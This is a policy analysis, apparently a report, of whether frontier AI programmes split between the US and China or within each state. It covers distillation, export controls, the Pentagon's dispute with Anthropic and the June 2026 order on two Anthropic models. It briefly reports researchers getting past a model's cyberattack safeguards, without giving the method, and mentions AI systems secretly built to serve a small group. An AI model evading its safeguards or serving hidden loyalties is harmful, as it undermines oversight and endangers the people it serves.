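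The two governments disagree about whether this is theft. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. It describes teams that share premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and a grey market of proxy services that hide where requests come from. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, distil models. It promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

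The legal dispute matters less here than how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data, and Moonshot denies that it accounts for the gains in its Kimi K3 model. If the American official is right, Chinese progress still depends on access to American models, and hosted access still ties the two countries together despite attempts to block it.

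So far the US government has threatened more than it has done. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no Chinese developer had been added to the list for distillation by mid-October. The practical defences came from companies such as Anthropic, which changed its service so that users can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning.

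In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, the economist Alicia García-Herrero (2026) generalises from this contrast between chips and models, arguing that whether a layer can split depends on whether a single actor can control it. Chips can be controlled because a few companies make them and customs officers can count them. Models cannot, because nobody can recall open weights, distillation leaves hardly any trace, and a government would have to police every developer to restrict use. Even a cut in hosted access, such as the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models, leaves open weights and distillation available. She expects hardware to split while software remains porous.

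American policy fits her account. The White House's framework for frontier models leaves open models alone, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported, and the best open models are Chinese. Officials had considered other measures, including an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they accepted liability for security breaches, but had settled on none. At the weights layer, Chinese models therefore enter the United States freely, although the strongest American weights have never reached China because their owners do not publish them.

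García-Herrero's objection weakens the claim that a border can completely separate two AI programmes much more than it weakens the claim that states will split first. A split in chips is still a split if knowledge continues to cross the border. Leaked software is also worth less without hardware. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, and a developer with few chips cannot serve many customers however good its model is. Leaks may even speed up the split, since each round of American controls since 2023 has closed a gap left by the previous one.

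If a partial break between states counts, then a partial break within a state, such as one sealed laboratory team, must count too, and so must a partial joint programme, such as a shared supercomputer. Counting partial cases for only one outcome would decide which comes first by definition.

China's effort to build its own chips will determine whether the break in hardware lasts. In May 2024 Beijing set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs at nearly the level of leading Western developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects China to fall further behind American models at first, then become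 less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If he is right, the restrictions will work for a few years, but the break in hardware will continue after they lose their effect.

### Why a programme at home might hold together

Export law gives the American government no way to separate one group of Americans from another. Washington imposes controls on foreigners but asks its own companies to cooperate. The November rule introduced licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American-owned companies there if they report certain information. The White House framework for frontier models is more lenient still, because it lets developers decide whether to submit a closed model for review before release.

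Governments also have more motive to split from rival states than to divide their own laboratories. Moolenaar's statement about a foremost enemy wins votes, and no comparable slogan exists for keeping Google's engineers away from OpenAI's. American laboratories already compete, so the government gains little by dividing them further.

This is nevertheless the weakest of the four premises. A government can divide a domestic programme through secrecy rules and defence contracts, neither of which needs a new law, and the Defense Department's label on Anthropic in March 2026 showed that it was willing to act against an American supplier. Public documents are also a skewed record, because the government has to publish export rules so that companies can obey them but deliberately keeps new secrecy compartments quiet. Observers who date splits from these documents will tend to find that the split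 between states came first, even when it did not.

### Countries that buy from both sides

For most of the world, the four premises do not all hold. In *The Two Empires of AI*, Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, and Christopher Ahlberg, a technology entrepreneur, argue that an independent frontier programme needs a small pool of exceptional people, huge amounts of electricity and investors who can wait years for a return. In their opinion, only the United States and China have all three. They give Britain as an example of a country that falls short. It had the talent to create DeepMind, but Google bought the company in 2014, and American export controls would apply to its work in a crisis. Tanner and colleagues rate Europe more highly, ranking it with the two great powers as strong in every layer except computing hardware.

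Governments are nevertheless spending on national programmes. Aaronson's figures include an estimated $3.1 billion of US government research funding in 2024 (up from $2.45 billion in 2021), £100 million that Britain announced in 2024, a Saudi plan to invest $40 billion, and a European Union plan for €200 billion. These sums are not comparable, because the American figure is one year of public research money, while the European one is a target that includes private investment. Neither includes spending by American companies. Aaronson argues that most countries cannot match even these amounts.

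Much of the money goes to American suppliers. Stanford HAI found that by June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported construction of "AI factories", ready-made computing centres for AI, in 25 countries, from Ecuador to Vietnam. Sovereign AI reportedly brings the company about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. Each programme adds a customer that Washington could cut off. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which Stanford HAI reads as an admission that such an order could come.

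The experts at the Carnegie and Stanford workshop of June 2026 widely regarded full self-sufficiency as unfeasible. According to the Stanford FSI memo, buyer countries instead want guaranteed access to foreign models and chips, plus enough domestic capacity to cope if they lose it. They will often settle for cheaper models that work in local languages and want frontier models only for a few special purposes. Some hope to deter a cut-off by controlling something that suppliers need, such as minerals, cheap energy or a large market. That leverage may work only once, because a supplier that has suffered from it will look elsewhere. These countries have no motive to break with either side, and building a "third stack" of their own would require them to pool their purchasing, which would be difficult, according to the memo.

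Any early split for these countries would therefore be a by-product of the contest between the two leaders. The November rule has already brought such a split closer, although only a refused licence would complete it. The rule raised the number of countries for which the United States requires licences to ship advanced chips from about 40 to about 45. American officials added the five because they fear that chips will pass through them to China, not because of anything the countries' own AI programmes have done. The rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American export system. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption even in Israel, a close partner, because Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new terms. Only those that already hold a separate "approved" status will escape it. By contrast, American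 officials apply a presumption of approval to licences for the United Arab Emirates.

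## The argument that domestic programmes will split first

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Fifteen weeks later his administration barred foreigners from two of the company's models, so in this case the US government cut off its own agencies before it cut off other countries. People who expect programmes to split domestically first can point to three mechanisms. Governments and developers may close off more of their work as models become more dangerous. Agencies and companies may shut one another out because they are rivals. National and regional lawmakers may disagree, leaving a model on sale in one part of a country but not in another.

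All three can work quickly because they need no help from abroad. American chip controls depend on cooperation from Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, but Washington can restrict access to a laboratory in California with a contract and a list of approved people. It is less clear whether Washington has a reason to keep those restrictions in place for long.

### Restricting dangerous models

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Mythos Preview, that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Because this skill helps attackers as well as defenders, the company did not put the model on general sale. Instead, it gave access to about 40 vetted organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reported that these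 partners went on to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

Project Glasswing is weak evidence of a national programme breaking up, because its membership crosses borders. The Decoder cites a report that British intelligence services obtained the model through the UK's AI Security Institute when most American companies could not get it. It also may not have been a split, because the seller did not want to sell.

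OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better example. On 26 June the company released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. This was a split within a state because most of the Americans who had to wait would have needed a different employer to get access, though foreign customers had to wait too. The split was short, as the administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

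The government was still designing a formal procedure for such cases. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), having called off an earlier signing because he feared slowing innovation. The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and a framework for early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would decide which models counted as "covered". The developer of a covered model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and the two would choose the "trusted partners" who got access next, ahead of the public. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any reading that would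 create a compulsory licence.

Only authorised people may see a secret benchmark. In a law firm briefing, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to plan for staff with security clearances. Like any secret contract, the benchmark could therefore divide a laboratory's staff by citizenship.

Most people also cannot see the scheme's rules. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and then briefed companies on it privately. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without reading it. Open-source developers were largely missing from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for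 testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. However, OpenAI did say that it had submitted its Astra model. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

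Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, in which he argues that the scheme amounts to licensing and that companies will comply because they saw what the government did to Anthropic in June. The think tank opposes the administration, and the article's most alarming scenario, in which a president approves one company's model and blocks a competitor's, is hypothetical. But the GPT-5.6 launch supports his main point, because OpenAI changed it after only a request. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a voluntary scheme will miss dangerous models if large developers decline to join or the criteria are too narrow.

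Secrecy would split a programme lastingly only if insiders kept a model to themselves for a long time, and so far they have not. Project Glasswing grew from about 40 organisations to almost 200, and GPT-5.6 was restricted for about two weeks. Developers have a strong motive to widen access, since a model that few people can use earns little. Restricting a model for a year would also protect very little if open-weight models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, because anyone could download something comparable within months of its release. The lag could lengthen, though, and laboratories may hold back their best models for longer than outsiders can see.

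Some compartments are meant to be permanent. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a family of Anthropic models for national security work. Once the government has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what officials type into it. This protects military secrets, but it also means that Anthropic's staff, who know most about the model's faults, cannot monitor it in the uses where a fault would matter most. The American rule that would have restricted exports of model weights never took effect. So if Anthropic also keeps its uncleared staff away from Claude Gov, then on the loose version, access to model weights split within a state before any split between states.

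### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Trump's order to the agencies grew out of a contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would exclude it as a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created with foreign saboteurs in mind, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without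 restrictions.

He chose exclusion. Within a week the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the agency that buys technology for much of the government had cancelled or blocked Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, stopped work that relied on it. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. These agencies lost hosted access they already had, so this was a split within a state on the loose version.

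The government was divided over Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his own under secretaries emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos Preview. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model, while the department argued in court that the company's technology was a danger to national security. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum on making the best models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. By the end of the month, parts of the NSA had lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes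 limits*).

Two courts then reached different conclusions. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the measures in March, which restored the earlier position for the civilian agencies after about a month. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. But the Defense Department had also designated the company under a second statute, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that on 18 November the government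 urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even if the exclusion lasts beyond March 2027, it will not meet the strict version, which requires a branch of government to lose all the frontier models that others can use. The Pentagon lost only one company's. By May it had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which bore out Hegseth's statement to Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. Competition between laboratories makes it easy for a government to expel one of them, so such splits are more likely but less serious. They still have drawbacks. Seventeen former national security officials asked the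 appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI and discourage developers from building in safeguards. They cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Rivalry between the companies has caused much less division. They have always kept their weights from one another, and they cooperated when they faced a shared danger. Google and Microsoft, which both develop their own models, joined Project Glasswing and used a competitor's model.

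### Federal and state law

American states have passed AI laws faster than Congress has, and the Trump administration wants to limit these laws. In June 2026 the Justice Department was supporting a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that treat some groups unfairly. The same month, members of both parties published a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

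Later proposals, by contrast, would leave stronger state laws in force. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the three main ones before Congress in early December, each of which would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None has passed. If one did, developers would face a national minimum and, in some states, further duties.

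Such a patchwork leads to a split only if a company pulls out of a state. This has happened with simpler technology. In 2022 Meta switched off some face filters for users in Texas and Illinois because of those states' laws on biometric data. Whether AI developers do the same will depend on the type of law. A company that has published a safety plan to comply with California law would gain almost nothing by leaving the state, because the plan is already public everywhere. But a company can avoid a Colorado law on what a model may do to people there by switching the product off in that state. The most likely regional split is the loss of particular products, such as software for screening job applicants, rather than a frontier model. For the layers that matter most here, disagreement between national and regional law is the weakest of the three mechanisms.

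### The same test for China

Several strong developers in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, also compete for customers, staff and chips. They are less sealed off from one another than the American companies because most of them publish their models' weights. Moonshot based the design of its 2025 Kimi K2 model closely on one that DeepSeek had published, and Alibaba is a large investor in Moonshot. But Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed.

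This could change if a Chinese model became as good as Mythos at breaking into computer systems. Beijing might then forbid its developer to publish the weights, and rivals and universities that build on such weights would lose access to them. That would be a sharper split within China than any in the United States so far, because so many Chinese developers now rely on published models.

A chip shortage is the more likely cause of a split within China. Huawei cannot make enough chips for everybody, and the American rule of November 2026 threatens the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the shortage worsens, the government may decide which laboratories get chips first. Those left out would fall behind, and a split between the United States and China would have caused a split within China.

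Regional law in China offers little support for the argument that domestic programmes will split first. Shanghai and Shenzhen passed AI laws in 2022, mainly to promote the industry, but since 2023 companies that offer generative AI to the public have followed a single set of national rules. A province cannot keep a stricter law that Beijing opposes, whereas California can keep one that Washington opposes unless Congress or a court overrules it.

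Outsiders know much more about American disputes than about Chinese ones. Anthropic could sue the US government, and the lawsuit put internal emails on the public record. A similar dispute between the Chinese military and a developer might never become public. The larger number of known American splits is therefore poor evidence that the American programme is more divided than the Chinese one.

### The case for a single national project

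Many people have argued that the United States will, or should, combine its frontier laboratories in one government-led project, which counts against the view that domestic programmes are bound to break up. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would be running such a project by 2027 or 2028. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which kept information in strict compartments while building the first atomic bombs.

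The case for a combined project rests on cost, security and caution. Training runs become more expensive with each generation, and a combined project could pool all the companies' chips. The government could protect it against foreign spies with methods that private firms lack. Without domestic competitors close behind, it could also take the time to stop and test a dangerous model.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines these claims. It comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. The note compares one Western project with several in three respects.

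A merger would remove most racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain racing without a merger. Competition also has benefits, such as giving companies a reason to expose faults in each other's models. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might enlarge the American lead, which would give the project more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond with a merger of its own, and a large bureaucracy might be slower than several companies. Stopping would also be politically difficult for a project founded to beat China.

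On concentration of power, Forethought is more certain about the direction, though not the size, of the effect. A single project would have no Western competitor and would work closely with the government. Fewer outside experts would be able to detect wrongdoing, including AI systems secretly built to serve a small group, and the risk of a coup would rise. Lawmakers could add protections, such as a duty to let other companies sell versions of the project's models. But a government could later drop these protections, whereas several competing companies would have to offer good models to the public to survive.

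A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft and better means of defending them. It would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew very large, its many employees and buildings would give spies more ways in. Forethought suspects that a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have more reason to mount one.

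It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably be harmful overall because it would concentrate power. The authors call their note rough and stress their uncertainty. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) at under 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is much greater could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer the merger, if it would slow the race.

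The events of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. Forethought assumed that governments could regulate racing between Western companies, but the American framework is voluntary and its benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so it does little to limit the race. However, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was an independent company with other customers and access to the courts. If every frontier laboratory had belonged to one government project, none would have been able to refuse.

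### Whether a merger is likely

Forethought disputes the claim, often made by supporters of a merger, that one is inevitable and the only choice is between a good version and a bad one. One argument for inevitability is that rising costs will force the industry down to a single project. Suppose that total revenue from AGI is *R* and that each project spends *C* to build it. Two projects that share the market equally earn *R*/2 each, so costs rule out a second project only if *R* is less than 2*C*. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because two competitors would charge less than a monopolist and total revenue would shrink. American law also makes it difficult for companies to form a monopoly.

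The national security argument is that the government will want control. Forethought replies that the government can get much of what it wants through contracts and partnerships. Washington has so far taken this approach by buying models, asking for early access and threatening a company that rejected its terms, but it has not merged any laboratories.

Fear of foreign attack is a further obstacle. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that seems to be heading for sole control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might steal model weights, corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and warns that an American Manhattan Project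 for AI would invite it. A huge government site would be hard to hide, and its purpose would be obvious.

This argument depends less on the number of projects than the example suggests. China would have as much reason to fear a private American company that was about to build superintelligence as a government project with the same prospects. But a national project reveals the state's intentions and puts many of the targets in one place. If governments take the threat seriously, they will either avoid merging projects or merge them in secret, and a secret merger would need the same compartments that divide a programme at home.

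A merger would let researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic work together, but colleagues without clearances would lose access to frontier models and research, as would universities, ordinary customers and probably most foreign staff. If that lasted a year, it would meet the strict definition of a split within a state for both model weights and research knowledge. The pressure to merge therefore weakens the case that rivalry causes splits but strengthens the case that secrecy does. Forethought mentions a milder design, in which the project does only the basic training and safety testing and must share models close to its best with private companies, which would then adapt and sell them. How far a merger divided the country would depend largely on whether its rules included such a sharing requirement.

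### Whether separate laboratories can fragment

Critics of the whole argument say the American laboratories were never united, so their separateness shows only that the United States failed to unite them.

The objection rules out rivalry between companies as evidence of a domestic split. It also rules out most of the Chinese evidence, since Alibaba and DeepSeek were separate from the start.

The objection that OpenAI and Anthropic never belonged to one programme does not apply to the government's actions, which cut or delayed ties between the companies and their customers. The Treasury and the State Department were using Claude before they cut it off, and the parts of the NSA that lost Mythos 5 had been using it. OpenAI and its customers were about to do business when the government asked the company to wait. That leaves a handful of real splits. Most were partial or lasted only weeks, and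 the longest, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, removed one of the department's several suppliers.

A country's failure to unite its own programmes still affects the order in which splits and joint programmes occur. A foreign government that wanted a joint programme with the United States would have to deal with several competing companies and with an administration that was recently in court against one of them. The companies can also make arrangements that Washington has not, as Anthropic did when it admitted organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. A country with one national project would be easier to negotiate with, but it would also have more secrets to protect and less reason to let others in.

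## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two American models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night no customer could use either. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing.

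On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to do so.

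At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, saying it now needed a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

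Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to the model, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On paper, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

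### The dispute over the danger

In the letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report on iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials talked to the press more about the weakness in the safeguards than about this risk. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reported that one official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Asked why the order covered only Anthropic, an official said no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

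David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said the government acted "reluctantly" because Anthropic put sales of its consumer model ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation, not a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that he credited such evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

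Anthropic objected that the letter contained no details of the danger and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the reported technique exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It later tested several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so a government that withdrew a model over every narrow weakness would stop new releases throughout the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law setting out a transparent process for doing so.

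More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report after Anthropic showed it to her, thought the government's response went far beyond what the findings justified. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them and found both versions extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how CAISI's work could have justified the order, but the government has not published its evaluation. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often.

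The public evidence on this weakness favours the company, but it does not settle the government's wider worry that a model with these abilities went on general sale before officials had repaired their own systems.

Neither concern explains why access should depend on nationality. An American criminal could exploit a weakness in the safeguards as easily as a Russian spy, and Anthropic was already trying to keep foreign adversaries out. Officials first asked the company to withdraw the model altogether and, when it refused, turned to export law. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no proportionate remedy. A dispute between the US government and a Californian company thus became a split between states, largely because the government's quickest legal tool applied to foreigners.

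### How a private letter can require a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls a product by publishing a rule that lists it, and every exporter must comply. No listing covered Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that the bureau can send these letters without the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

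Such a letter still needs a legal basis, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two for this one. The first is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. It fits China and Russia, but the order also excluded Canadians and Britons. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the act's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Representative Liccardo's office.

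The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A "foreign person" is someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the rule depends on immigration status as well as nationality. An Indian engineer with a green card could have kept working on Fable 5, while an Indian colleague on a temporary visa would have needed a licence.

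### Whether using a model counts as receiving it

A deemed export requires a "release", and it is doubtful that a customer who queries a hosted model receives one, since the weights and source code stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the cloud is not an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

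The government's best reply may be that foreign laboratories can obtain some of the technology by using hosted access for distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude that version. The analogy is legally sound, but distillation has become routine in the Chinese AI industry, while reconstructing source code remains slow and inefficient.

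The law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers three things the government might be controlling. The model's weights are the easiest to defend as controlled technology, but a control on weights would affect foreign employees who work with them and not customers who never receive them. There is also an argument for controlling dangerous answers, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain hacking tools. That would justify blocking some answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also need evidence that the company's filters do not work. The broadest possibility, that any use of the model is an export, has the least support.

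The legal case for the order was therefore strongest for Anthropic's staff and weakest for its customers abroad. If a court had upheld only the control on weights, foreign customers would have regained access, but the staff would still have been divided by nationality.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, expects the problem to return because hosted models let foreigners use the technology without possessing it. It returned in November, when the bureau restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips. Even without a ruling, the June letter changed how companies behave. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau can limit a model's distribution if they ignore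 the voluntary review set up by Executive Order 14409.

### Britain and the other allies

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking Washington for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide. The reports rely on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with what happened. The organisations approved on 26 June were American, and Britain regained access to Fable 5 when everyone else did.

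Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The Next Web wrote that British hospitals and financial firms abruptly lost tools they had built into their work. Few of them probably depended heavily on a model that had been on sale for three days. The alarm was more about what Washington could do next time, since nuclear exchange between Britain and the United States had broken down during the Second World War. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a single provider.

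At the G7 summit in Évian, France, leaders suggested to Lutnick a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries or companies access to the strongest American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. President Emmanuel Macron led talks on the idea on 17 June with other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). A formal promise of access would have been a multinational arrangement, at least on the loose version, and the split had created the demand for it. But RUSI, a British defence research institute, found in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the summit produced nothing conclusive. Nine days after the talks, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" for his own list of organisations, which he could revise without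 asking any ally.

The allies kept working with Washington. In late June, while the models were still restricted, the European Union and several European governments joined the American-led Pax Silica group. After the reversal, the European Commission said it wanted to step up talks with Anthropic on obtaining Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments would work with the Americans where they could and "build around what we can't".

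A group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, also announced plans for a sovereign frontier model. Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI, so the order strengthened an existing policy. In August five Democratic senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that customers might turn to Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory had roughly doubled after the order, though share prices reflect investors' expectations more than customers' behaviour.

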